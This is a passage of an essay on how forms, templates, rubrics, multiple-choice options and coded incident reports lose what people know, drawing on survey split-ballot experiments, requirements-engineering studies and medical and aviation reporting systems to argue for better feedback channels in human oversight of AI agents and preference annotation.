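| An unstated fact about the customer's field | 12% | 61% |
| An unstated goal | 4% | 8% |
| Something neither person had known | 16% | 12% |
| Nothing | 9% | 4% |

Ferrari and colleagues call these numbers merely informative. They classified their own interviews, using categories they had developed from the same material. Ferrari's earlier research was on ambiguity, so he probably asked more follow-up questions than most analysts would. The researchers also couldn't count misunderstandings that never surfaced. In an interview about a smart lift, for example, neither person mentioned safety certification.

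The difference between the two groups is still relevant to AI oversight, because a specialist overseer is likely to leave out facts about her field, and a developer from outside it would not know to ask about them.

A form would have hidden most of these clues. The bus customer would have ticked "waiting time" and "position", and the developer would have built both without hearing about the traffic. But one of the most useful questions in the study looked like a form field. The analyst asked the art historian whether his pictures of paintings were JPEG or TIFF, and the historian replied that there was no digital archive. Many of the pictures existed only on paper. In conversation he could reject the question's premise, but a required field with two options would have made him pick a format or give up.

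### Shipman and Marshall's four reasons

Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall spent years designing interactive systems and working with their users. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, they trace many unexpected difficulties to users being unwilling or unable to make structure, content or procedures explicit, and they give four reasons why people resist formal input.

The first reason is mental overhead. Suppose the engineer's approval prompt included a form that required her to classify her objection as legal, technical or financial and rate its severity. She would have to learn what the categories meant and divide her worry among them while trying to finish the clean-up. The second reason is tacit knowledge. She cannot enter a suspicion she has not yet put into words.

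The third reason is premature structure. The engineer can give a sensible severity rating after she has talked to finance, but the form requires one before then. The fourth is that a structure often fits only one situation. Categories that work for a database team may be useless to an auditor reading the same record, or to the engineer herself a month later.

Shipman and Marshall also describe design students who had to set out their reasoning as issues, possible answers, and arguments for and against. Recordings of their discussions showed that they already argued in this pattern. They had the knowledge to fill in the format, but they found it hard to label each piece. Polanyi's theory would predict this, since labelling draws attention away from the design and towards the parts of the argument. If he is right, even a form that closely follows an overseer's own reasoning may be hard for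 her to complete.

Their argument rests on experience with particular systems, not on controlled experiments. Users of some of these systems rejected or got around the required structure. They advise designers to match the degree of formality to the user's goals and situation, and suggest that some structure can come later. They do not want to abolish formality, which they consider impossible in computing.

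### One worry in two templates

Requirements engineers often use sentence templates, which are less restrictive than a drop-down list but still prescribe what a statement must contain. To see what they do to a worry, suppose the engineer writes:

"I'm not happy about the agent deleting old customer tables, because someone in finance mentioned a spring audit and I don't know whether it covers them."

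EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, came out of the engine maker Rolls-Royce. It offers a handful of sentence patterns built around the word "shall". A requirement triggered by an event begins with "when", one that applies during a continuing state begins with "while", and one about unwanted behaviour uses "if" and "then". In EARS, the engineer's worry might become:

"When the agent proposes to delete a table of customer records, the agent shall request confirmation from the finance department."

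A user story describes a requirement from the point of view of a person who wants it. The usual pattern is "As a [role], I want [goal], so that [benefit]", which gives:

"As a database engineer, I want the agent to check with finance before it deletes customer tables, so that the auditors can get the records they need."

| Part of the original worry | EARS | User story |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is worrying | Kept | Kept |
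| Who is worried | Lost | Kept, as a role |
| The audit | Lost | Kept, as a reason |
| The audit is in the spring | Lost | Lost |
| The engineer heard about it second-hand | Lost | Lost |
| She doesn't know whether it covers these tables | Lost | Replaced by an assumption that it does |

Both templates also helped by making the engineer decide what the agent should do, which her own sentence left out. A programmer can build the EARS version and test whether it works. But she was worried about one audit, and the rule now applies to every customer table for as long as the software runs.

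A careful writer could keep the doubt by ending the user story with "so that we find out whether the audit covers them". The template allows this but has no slot to remind her to do it.

### Experiments on templates and wording

Templates have measurable benefits. Molenaar and Dalpiaz report a 2018 study by Kopczyńska and colleagues of non-functional requirements, which specify how well a system must work, such as how fast or secure it must be. People who used templates wrote more complete requirements than people who worked without them, which also made the requirements easier to verify. Kopczyńska and colleagues noted that projects too often neglect such requirements, especially when they are hard to write or seem obvious. These are also two of the reasons customers withhold knowledge, so templates appear to help with part of the problem.

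The catalogue contained 400 templates. Across 40 projects, about 20% of the templates covered almost 80% of the requirements, and the average project used less than 10% of the catalogue. If a developer kept only the 80 most popular templates, about a fifth of the requirements would no longer have one. An approval form that listed only the most common objections would likewise leave out some that people have. Even the full catalogue can remind people only of topics its compilers included.

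The choice of template also matters. Kubiaczyk and Jarzębowicz (2025), in *Non-Functional Requirements Documentation Techniques in Agile Software Development*, note that the documentation techniques common in agile projects, which build software in short cycles, may not be enough for non-functional requirements.

The wording of a requirement also affects the people who read it. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) gave postgraduate students the same 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to design it on paper. One group read a list of "ideas", with items such as "The system might measure calorie intake". Another read a list of "requirements", in which "shall" replaced "might". In a second experiment, the requirements were also listed in order of priority. Two judges, who did not know which list each designer had seen, rated the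 designs from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | List | Average originality | Average practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 42 people | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| Britain, 42 people | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland, 34 people | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland, 34 people | Prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

The formal wording made designs less original and more practical in both experiments, and all four differences were statistically significant. For many products, the gain in practicality is worth the loss of originality. The participants were students, and the samples were small.

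In experiments by Mohanani and colleagues, participants who read "shall" rated the same features as more important guides to their design than participants who read "might". If a template turns an overseer's "maybe check with finance" into "shall request confirmation", a developer who acts on the completed form is likely to treat a passing doubt as a settled need. The experiments cannot show whether a template limits what people report, because they varied what designers read.

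To avoid this, Mohanani and colleagues suggest recording how certain a requirement is, such as an 80% certainty that a system will need encryption. This supports adding a structured field for certainty, where the engineer could put the chance that the audit covers her tables at 30%. Neither template prompted her to give that estimate.

### What a rubric can leave out

Experts who help to train and grade AI models increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A grader, often another language model, checks an answer against each criterion. A simple version of the score is

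score = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the weight of criterion i, and c_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric can hold much more than a comparison, because the expert writes the criteria in her own words and a developer can see which of them an answer failed.

An overseer who writes a rubric still has to think of the criteria. Suppose she scores an agent's deletion proposals by awarding 3 points for naming the table, 4 for confirming that no program has read it for a year, and 3 for asking permission. A proposal to delete the customer table that does all three scores 10 out of 10, even if it never asks about audits. A model trained on this rubric would get no reward for asking about them, because she didn't include that criterion.

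Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe a system that learns one professional's way of working. It scores each answer on six qualities that the professional helped define, including whether the answer sticks to approved sources, gives a clear next step and reflects the nuances of the person's concern. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for a clear next step fell to 0.770. A single overall score would have hidden most of that problem.

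Weber and Taneja accept that experts cannot fully articulate much of what they know, and add that many accounts of a professional's method will fit any limited set of observations. In their pilot, turning the professional's material into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. However, a language model awarded those scores using the same six qualities, so the scores could not reveal a quality that the rubric lacked.

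One way to look for missing criteria would be to have the professional rank some new answers without the rubric, then compare her ranking with the rubric-based one. Where they disagreed, she could explain her choice with both answers in front of her, as the surveyors did on board. Weber and Taneja already collect something similar by letting the professional correct the system's answers. They give each correction a weight of 1 and each comparison by the automated judge a weight of 0.35. A correction can reflect a quality that nobody put in the rubric, but someone still has to work out why she made it.

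### Why a blank text box is not enough

The customers in Ferrari's interviews could say whatever they liked, but they didn't mention the traffic or the paper archive until the analyst asked. Sutcliffe and Sawyer point out that ordinary language lets people express a great deal but is prone to ambiguity, which lists and templates can reduce. In an interview, the analyst can ask what an ambiguous remark means, but there may be nobody to do so when an overseer types one into a comment box.

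A good prompt can help people remember. In *Using non-functional requirements templates for elicitation*, Kopczynska and Nawrocki (2014) studied a method built around short brainstorming sessions and supported by requirements templates. Each session covers one quality, such as security or reliability, from an international software standard. The standard supplies topics that participants might not have thought of, and the brainstorming lets them say things that the templates don't cover.

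Diagrams can serve a similar purpose. Benfell (2020), in *Modeling functional requirements using tacit knowledge*, explains that the symbols in a standard software diagram give analysts and customers something to talk about and help frame questions. But the vocabulary comes from software development, so customers may not be able to tell how the diagram represents their views.

"Could anyone outside your team need these records?" is probably a better prompt for the database engineer than "Any comments?" The specific question would remind her of finance, and she could answer in a few words. But it works because the designer guessed that other departments might matter, and it would do little for an engineer with a different worry.

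An overseer with only a vague feeling may find it easier to react to concrete alternatives. The agent could offer to delete the table now or move it to an archive for six months. If she is comfortable with archiving it but not with deleting it, she has learned that she is worried about losing the records for good.

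## How the listed options change the answer

Asking the engineer whether to delete or archive a table may help her work out what is bothering her, but it may also steer her away from the audit. Survey researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how a question's form affects the answers, and listing the possible answers can have a very large effect.

### Split-ballot experiments

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly split a sample of people in half and give each half a different version of the same question. Random halves should hold nearly the same opinions, so a large difference in their answers must come from the change in the question. A closed question lists the possible answers, and an open question lets people answer in their own words.

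Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Half chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The other half answered in their own words, and the researchers later sorted those answers into categories.

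| Answer | Closed question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplishment (open category: stimulating work) | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Advancement (open category: promotion) | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Anything not on the card | 1% | nearly 60% |

The missing answers were common among people who answered freely, 17% of whom mentioned satisfaction or liking the job, 15.4% pleasant work and 14.9% working conditions.

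The card itself may have been bad, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new list based on what people had said in the open version and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the two halves still chose the shared categories at different rates.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) reports a similar test from just after the 2008 US presidential election. Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was one of five listed issues, 58% chose it, but only 35% named it when there was no list. Without the list, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five, compared with only 8% of those given the list, although they were also free to name something else.

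For *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. One version of the question was open. For the other, they deliberately listed four problems that hardly anyone would volunteer (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and told people they could name a different one if they preferred. Only about 2% of those who got the open version named any of the four, but 60% of those who saw the list picked one. The share choosing public schools was 1% with the open version and 32% with the list.

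In their other experiment, they asked people about the most important national or world events and changes of the previous half-century. According to the political science site Good Authority, only 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer. About 30% chose it from a list that also included the Second World War, the exploration of space, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the Vietnam War.

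The list in the first experiment was probably misleading, since it is hard to believe that a third of Americans really thought schools were the country's biggest problem. But people trying to think of an "event" may not think of an invention like the computer, and may sincerely rank it first once somebody mentions it. Schuman and Presser found an even larger gap when they asked what children most need to learn. IntroPsych's *Other Problems with Polls* reports that 61.5% chose "to think for themselves" from a list, while 4.6% volunteered it. Many parents who care about independent thinking might not come up with that phrase unaided.

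### Why an "other" option recovers so little

In Pew's test, 43% of people gave an unlisted answer to the open version of the question, and 8% gave one when they saw the list. Allowing other answers alongside the list therefore captured less than a fifth of the unlisted answers. The share was roughly two-fifths with Schuman and Scott's list of unpopular problems. About 93% of people gave some other answer to the open question, and 39% did so despite the list. The share could be higher because their question explicitly invited other answers or because their list was visibly odd.

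Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, conclude that adding "other" to a list is generally ineffective, because people tend to keep to the specific choices offered. One likely reason is that people assume the list shows which answers count. In one experiment they describe, far fewer people named crime as the nation's most important problem when the question was open than when crime was on the list. Respondents had presumably thought of crime as a local problem until the list showed that it qualified as a national one. Similarly, an engineer who sees "technical error", "cost" and "security" above an "other" box may conclude that a rumour about an audit is not the kind of information the developer wants.

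The other likely reason is effort. Krosnick and Presser divide answering into four steps: working out what the question means, searching memory, forming a judgement, and matching it to one of the options. Tired or uninterested people often satisfice, meaning they take the first acceptable answer. Choosing a listed option spares them the writing and most of the memory search that "Other" requires.

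These reasons call for different designs. If the engineer thinks her concern is out of bounds, the prompt could include a note that reasons outside the list are welcome. If she is tired, a button that pauses the deletion and lets her explain later would probably help her more.

The wording of a single option can also change the answer. In January 2002, Pew asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 52% chose it. An AI agent that writes its own multiple-choice questions can unintentionally shift answers in the same way.

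Even the order of yes-or-no questions can change the result. Kalton and Schuman describe a survey that asked whether a family's income was above a series of amounts. When the interviewer started at $5,000 and worked up, 37.5% of people reported $15,000 or more. When the interviewer started at $25,000 and worked down, 63.7% did. People also tend to agree with statements they hear. In another experiment, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, but only 43.2% disagreed when the statement said social conditions were more to blame. An approval prompt always presents the agent's proposal as the thing to agree with, so some approvals may reflect this tendency.

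Pollsters shuffle the options in a question because their order affects the answers. On paper or on screen, people favour options near the top, while over the telephone they favour the ones they hear last. Shuffling spreads this bias evenly across the options but does not remove it. Shuffling would suit a list of possible objections better than a pair of approve and reject buttons, where an overseer used to one layout could easily press the wrong one.

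### What open questions miss

A list can remind people of things they care about but would not have thought of at that moment. Open answers depend more on what is already on people's minds. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) counts this as an advantage when researchers want to measure attention, because no list draws people towards particular topics. It is a disadvantage for a developer who wants to know every objection an overseer has.

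Critics have also suspected that open questions measure how articulate people are. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, tested this with American election surveys. Almost everyone answered the open questions, and the few who didn't seemed to lack interest in the particular question rather than the ability to answer open questions in general. The experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that open answers, on balance, reflected people's important concerns. Both results support giving overseers a text box. But Geer studied political opinions, which people often discuss, and an overseer's half-formed suspicion may be much harder to put into words.

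Silber, Züll and Kühnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, found evidence against another worry, that people invent their reasons afterwards. The reasons people gave for not voting in Germany's 2013 election matched their answers to related closed questions and helped to predict whether they voted, which would be unlikely if the reasons were mere excuses. The match was closer after the election than before it. Before the election, 30% of the people who did not plan to vote blamed self-serving politicians and 10% gave circumstances such as illness or lack of time. In a separate sample after the election, 11% blamed politicians and 27% gave circumstances. An overseer may likewise give a better account of a decision she has just made than of one she expects to make.

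Closed questions sometimes produce better data than open ones. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence from the job experiments that well-constructed lists can classify people more accurately than open questions. Krosnick and Presser add that some people answer "don't know" to an open factual question even though they know the answer, because they are unsure of it or don't want to make the effort to recall it.

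Schuman and Scott concluded that pollsters should stop hoping to measure preferences "in an absolute sense" and should look at changes over time and differences between groups. Moore (2012), in *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)*, objects that this doesn't help pollsters, who have to publish single percentages. He compares two polls about new bicycle lanes in New York. One gave people an argument for each side and found 59% in favour, 35% against and 7% without a view. The other asked a neutral question that mentioned having no opinion, and found 23% in favour, 21% against and 56% without a view. Moore thinks researchers should be able to say which result is more realistic. He also quotes Eleanor Singer, who replied to the 1987 paper that a change over time still depends on one particular way of measuring.

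In his *Comment* on Moore's article, Schuman (2012) wrote that he would pay attention to a single reasonable poll but would prefer to have two versions, "since each tells us something different about public attitudes". He rejected both the belief that percentages are a literal picture of opinion and the belief that polls are worthless. When a medical society wanted a survey about research on animals from pounds, he agreed on the condition that an opponent help write it. The two sides agreed on most of the wording, and where they could not, Schuman ran both versions as a split ballot.

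If Schuman is right, a 95% approval rate does not mean that 95% of an agent's actions were fine. A fall from 95% to 80% with the same prompt and similar tasks would be more informative. But comparisons between groups can also depend on the list. In the first job experiment, men valued pay and advancement more than women did when both chose from the card, but the difference disappeared in the open version. A developer who compares the objections of lawyers and engineers could likewise mistake an effect of the list for a difference between the groups.

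### Answers from people who have no opinion

When a format requires an answer, even people who have nothing to report may give one. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Schuman and Presser asked people for their views on two proposed laws that almost nobody could have heard of, and 30% gave an opinion. When the question included an explicit "no opinion" option, the share fell to 10% or less.

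Asking beforehand whether people have an opinion usually raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Among those who still give an opinion, the balance between the sides usually stays about the same, so forcing people to answer often has little effect on the overall split. However, forcing answers has sometimes changed how people's opinions on different questions were related, and a reward model has to learn from such relationships.

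Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers have the same problem, drawing on sixty years of research in which people answered questions they had no view on or made up a view on the spot. They say developers should check that a response reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They accept that many comparisons of two concrete outputs probably reflect real preferences, especially where one output is clearly better. Responses are less likely to reflect real preferences when people judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

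Their data come from PRISM and PluriHarms, two existing sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, an annotator scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, and about 71% differed by no more than 15.

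These figures show that some annotators are inconsistent, but they are weaker evidence about why. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, largely because the exchange seemed too trivial for anyone to have a preference about it. They based that judgement on the content, and the annotators may instead have been careless. The 44 cases were also chosen because they were inconsistent, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

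The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This matters for safety training if the consistent annotators are right. But an annotator who scores every worrying request close to 100 will look consistent whatever the reason for those scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

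### Annotators who have to choose

Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the pattern of answers dramatically. They worked with ratings that people had already given on a scale, so their data could not show what such an option would do for AI training. A simple calculation shows what is at stake in a forced comparison. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers. Forty prefer A, ten prefer B, and fifty see no difference. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these gaps between the scores:

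| What the fifty undecided annotators do | Votes for A and B | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a tie, which the developer leaves out | 40 and 10 | 1.39 |
| Guess at random | 65 and 35 | 0.62 |
| Pick the longer answer, which is B | 40 and 60 | −0.41 |

If the undecided annotators guess at random, the gap between A and B shrinks, but A still wins. If they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, B can win even though four times as many annotators with a preference chose A. The developer cannot detect this from the votes, because they would be the same if 60 people had actually preferred B.

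*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses simulated data to argue that a reward model can seriously misjudge the strength of people's preferences if they see some pairs as ties but the developer doesn't let them say so. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) divided a training set into ten equal parts by estimated strength of preference and trained a reward model on each part. Models trained on pairs where the estimated preference was close to zero did about as well as random guessing. Developers would therefore probably lose little by letting people mark such pairs as ties.

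Some annotation projects already let annotators decline to pick a winner. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a check in which annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge", and were told explicitly that they did not have to force a preference. This is clearly better than two buttons, but the last option combines very different answers. Annotators might choose it because they know both responses are wrong, which is a fault in the model, or because they cannot judge, which points to a limit in their own knowledge or a problem with the question. Separate buttons would distinguish these answers with very little extra effort.

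None of these three papers gave extra options to only a random half of the annotators. The closest evidence comes from surveys that added a middle option to two-sided questions. Kalton and Schuman report that the share of neutral answers rose by 10 to 20 percentage points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. In the first series, the new neutral answers came evenly from both sides, so the balance between the sides did not change. In the second, the balance changed in two of the three experiments that tested for it. A tie button may therefore change which answer wins, as well as how many annotators pick a side.

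A tie button does not help an annotator who objects to the question. Suppose she must choose which of two replies gives more helpful advice on reading a partner's private messages, but she thinks the model should not give such advice at all. Choosing "tie" would suggest the replies are equally good, and choosing "both bad" would suggest that a better-written reply might be fine. She needs an option such as "this is the wrong question", preferably with room to explain.

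### How an overseer differs from a poll respondent

A trained overseer usually knows more about her subject than a poll respondent does, and has the case in front of her. Krosnick and Presser expect less satisficing from people who have already thought about a topic and believe that their answers will have useful consequences. An experienced engineer may also notice that the list leaves out her concern. For these reasons, experts' answers would probably shift less than the 20 to 60 points seen in the survey experiments.

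An overseer is worse off than a poll respondent in other ways. A respondent answers a question once, but an overseer may see the same prompt fifty times in a day, and fatigue encourages satisficing. Interviewers can write down an answer that isn't on the list, as Pew's did in 2008, but software with three buttons can't. An overseer may also prefer "approve", whatever the wording, because her manager wants the work finished.

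Pollsters want to know how common each opinion is, so they lose little by missing an answer that only 1% of people would give. An AI can lose more by missing a rare answer from its overseers. If only one overseer in a hundred has heard about an audit, her answer may be the only one that prevents a serious mistake.

Developers could measure the effect with their own split ballot. A random half of an agent's approval requests could include a fourth button for "pause and ask someone else", and the other half could keep the usual three. If overseers used the new button often, the developer could compare the two halves to see whether overseers would otherwise have approved or rejected those requests.

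## What coded incident reports leave out

A split ballot can show that a fourth button changes how often overseers approve requests, but not what a particular overseer would have said about a particular request without buttons. Incident reports come closer to showing this because many pair coded fields with a narrative by the same person.

Suppose the engineer had allowed the agent to delete the table, and the auditors asked for it in the spring. On her company's incident form, she might have picked "data loss" and "moderate severity". In the narrative, she might have added that she had heard about the audit and had doubts when she pressed the button. Someone who counted only the coded fields would learn that the company had lost data, but not that an overseer had foreseen the problem.

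The comparison is less controlled than a planned experiment because people fill in both parts in one sitting. Some forms also reserve the free text for whatever the fields don't cover, so a fact that appears in only one part doesn't indicate a fault. Neither part covers unreported events.

### Deaths filed under other categories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, known as MAUDE. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a report has codes for what went wrong with the device and how it affected the patient, a field for the type of event (such as death, serious injury or malfunction), and a narrative description.

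*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) looked for reports in which the narrative said the patient had died but the event type was something other than death. A language-processing program searched reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired" and picked out 290,141 reports of a serious injury or death. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and the other 138,996 as injuries, malfunctions or "other", or had left the category blank. The researchers then read a random 1,000 of the reports not filed as deaths and found that the patient had died in 23% of them.

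If that rate holds for all 138,996, about 31,552 deaths were in the wrong place. The share of all deaths that reporters had filed elsewhere is therefore

31,552 / (151,145 + 31,552) = 17%

The two percentages are easy to confuse. ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being 'miscategorized' in key US database, study finds* gave 23% as the share of reports about patients who died, but that share is 17%.

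The category influenced who read the report. According to the 2021 study, the FDA routinely gave a full review only to reports filed as deaths. MD+DI (2016) cites a government inspector who found in 2010 that the system randomly picked one in ten malfunction reports for review. Madris Kinard, a former FDA official who worked on the 2021 study, told MedTech Dive that about 150,000 reports were arriving every month, up from 65,000 in 2014. A clear sentence about a patient's death could easily go unread if the reporter had chosen "malfunction".

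The FDA disagrees with parts of this account. It told MedTech Dive that it reviews all reports, whatever their category, and that a report should count as a death only if the reporter believes the device caused or may have contributed to the death. Many of the disputed reports concerned devices for people who were already very ill. The researchers point out that reporters must also choose "death" when the cause is unknown. But the researchers counted every report in which the patient had died, so some of the 31,552 were probably in the right category.

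The form had an option for death, so a missing option can't explain the mismatch. Reporters may have chosen another category because they had to make one choice for an event in which the device malfunctioned and the patient died. Self-interest may also explain it, since manufacturers filed over 95% of the reports. We can't tell from the study how much each contributed. When one manufacturer, Cyberonics, checked 35,000 of its own reports, it found 108 in the wrong category, or about 0.3%. That rate is much lower partly because Cyberonics checked all its reports, not just those flagged by a search for deaths.

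Many complaints were never assigned a category because they never reached the FDA. MedTech Dive cites the study's example of Essure, a permanent birth control implant. Between 2002 and 2013, about 32,000 women reported problems to the manufacturer, but the FDA received only 1,023 reports.

AI developers could easily repeat the FDA's problem. Suppose a developer reads every comment attached to a rejection but only a few of those attached to approvals. If an engineer approves a deletion and adds "but check with finance first", the developer will probably never see that warning.

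### Complications that had no field

The right option was on the list in the device reports, but a German registry of stroke patients shows what happens when it is missing. *Decoding Complications* (Asperger, Weller and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,069 patients from 30 hospitals who had a procedure to open a blocked artery in the brain. At four points, from the procedure to a follow-up after 90 days, staff recorded common complications in structured fields and any others in free text.

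The researchers used GPT-5.4, a language model, to sort the free text into 89 categories. They then counted records, where one record means one complication in one patient at one of the four points. Leaving out deaths, there were 16,359:

| Where the complication appeared | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in free text, with no matching field | 7,546 | 46.1% |
| Only in free text, although a field existed | 1,345 | 8.2% |
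| Only in structured fields | 6,736 | 41.2% |
| In both | 732 | 4.5% |

Free text alone therefore held 54.3% of the records. Staff were supposed to use it for complications that had no field, so they had no reason to enter anything twice. This makes the loss formula from the first section badly misleading here, because it counts 1 − 732/9,623, or 92%, of the complications that staff had written down as lost by the fields.

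For the eight complications with a comparable field, the fields held 6,867 records and the free text added another 1,345. The fields alone thus captured 84% of what staff had recorded anywhere, so the loss was real but fairly modest.

The much larger group had no field at all. Pneumonia was the most common complication in this group, followed by urinary tract infection. At least 2,094 patients, or 11.6% of the total, had pneumonia, making it the second most common complication in the whole registry. A doctor can easily say "pneumonia", so this is not tacit knowledge, and the designers could have added a field for it. Asperger and colleagues suggest that infections, delirium and seizures may deserve their own fields in future.

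A compulsory yes-or-no field would also give a better count. When a doctor writes nothing about pneumonia, we can't tell whether the patient didn't have it or the doctor was in a hurry. The field separates these cases, provided people answer it honestly. Asperger and colleagues found that patients without a recorded complication were also more likely to lack a 90-day outcome, which suggests that some of them simply had less complete records.

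Having a text box didn't guarantee text, either. Of the 11,216 free-text entries, 2,068 contained only "yes" or "no".

### How far to trust the stroke figures

On the 1,000 entries the researchers used to refine GPT-5.4's instructions, about 92% of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it found about 93% of the labels it should have. Its combined score on 300 new entries was higher, at 96.5%. However, the two doctors who set the correct answers for those 300 entries saw the model's labels before reaching their final agreement, which may have drawn them towards those labels.

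If 8% of the records found only in free text were wrong, that would remove about 700 of the 8,891. Counting the complications the model missed would raise the number again. Errors of this size would not change the main result. However, the labels are sometimes broad, so a note about raised infection markers counted as an infection even if nobody had diagnosed one.

The researchers also checked whether the extra complications helped predict how patients fared, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. A model with basic facts about the patient and the procedure scored 0.797 for predicting who would recover well. Adding the number of complications in the structured fields raised this to 0.819, and adding specific complications from both sources raised it to 0.843. Once the model also had more detailed structured data, including a standard score of stroke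 severity at discharge, the gain from the last step fell to 0.002. For predicting death, it fell to zero.

So a single number recorded at discharge already reflected most of what the narratives could add to the forecast. Someone who only wants to predict which patients will do badly can largely ignore the free text, but a hospital that wants to prevent pneumonia needs it, because the severity score doesn't show why a patient got worse. Similarly, an AI agent's overall approval rate may predict fairly well whether customers will keep using it without showing the developer what to fix.

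### What maternity staff left out, and why

Missing fields don't explain everything that people leave out. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) analysed 400 consecutive incident reports from the maternity service of a British teaching hospital, then interviewed 14 of its clinicians, half of them midwives, about what they did and did not report.

The most common subjects in the reports were documentation discrepancies (29%), communication problems (26%), and the logistics of transferring patients (26%). In the interviews, clinicians said other things often went unreported, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), bullying, conflicts with colleagues, and risks to patients who spoke little English. They said even serious bleeding after birth often went unreported if the mother recovered well.

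Beecham and colleagues attribute some of this to the form, inferring that its mandatory fields and drop-down menus steered attention towards documentation, transfers and monitoring. Reports tended to be short and focused on tasks, and staff kept completing the same mandatory fields on those subjects. The inference is plausible and fits the survey experiments on listed options. But the researchers had no second form to compare it with, and transfers may really have been one of the things that went wrong most often.

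The form also seems to have contributed to the lack of reports about language barriers. Staff knew the barriers mattered but were unsure how to categorise them. A specific question about interpreters might have helped, just as a good prompt helps an overseer remember the finance department.

Fear better explains why staff rarely reported on colleagues. The system wasn't anonymous, and staff, especially junior ones, worried about what would follow if they reported somebody. They often dealt with such incidents informally instead. They could have described a colleague's behaviour in the narrative, and a few reports did mention staff conduct or conflict. More space wouldn't help a junior midwife who doesn't want her name on a complaint about a senior doctor.

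Unreported near misses are harder to attribute to a single cause. Clinicians disagreed about whether an event without harm was worth reporting, and they had no protected time to report one. But they also found the form long and the login troublesome. A busy midwife may be willing to spend two minutes reporting a near miss but not fifteen, so a long form makes the shortage of time worse.

Some had also stopped expecting a result. One midwife had often filled in the recommendations box but could not recall ever getting a response.

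These findings come from one hospital and from clinicians who volunteered to talk about reporting, so they may have had stronger views than their colleagues. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by the same group, gives the findings some support. It covered 15 studies from seven countries, with systems that ranged from paper forms to electronic platforms. Under-reporting of near misses was one of the main gaps across these studies, so it would be hard to blame any particular form. The barriers to reporting included workplace culture and lack of time as well as poor systems.

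For AI oversight, near misses may be the most important item on the clinicians' list. When an overseer stops an agent from deleting the wrong table, the log records an ordinary rejection. Unless she takes the time to explain, the developer won't learn how close the agent came to causing damage.

### Aviation's reliance on narratives

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States treats the narrative as the main part of the report. NASA has run the system since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in reports voluntarily. They fill in fields on things such as the aircraft, the weather and their own experience, then describe in their own words how the problem arose, what contributed to it and what might prevent it from recurring.

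Analysts with a background in aviation read the reports and then add codes, so the pilot doesn't have to decide which category her experience belongs to. The analysts can also phone her if something is unclear, much as the analyst in Ferrari's interviews asked his customers what they meant. When they finish, they remove the details that would identify her.

The system also gives people a reason to be frank. The regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if she reported it within ten days, although this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have much less of the fear that kept maternity staff quiet. We can't credit the free text alone for what pilots disclose, because ASRS changed the format and the consequences of reporting at the same time.

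Narratives have drawbacks here too. People choose whether to report, so NASA cannot tell how common a problem is from the number of reports about it. The system also depends on experts to read and code the accounts. A company whose overseers answer thousands of approval prompts a day could not telephone them about every answer, but it could follow up on the few cases where someone wrote down a doubt.

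### What narratives leave out

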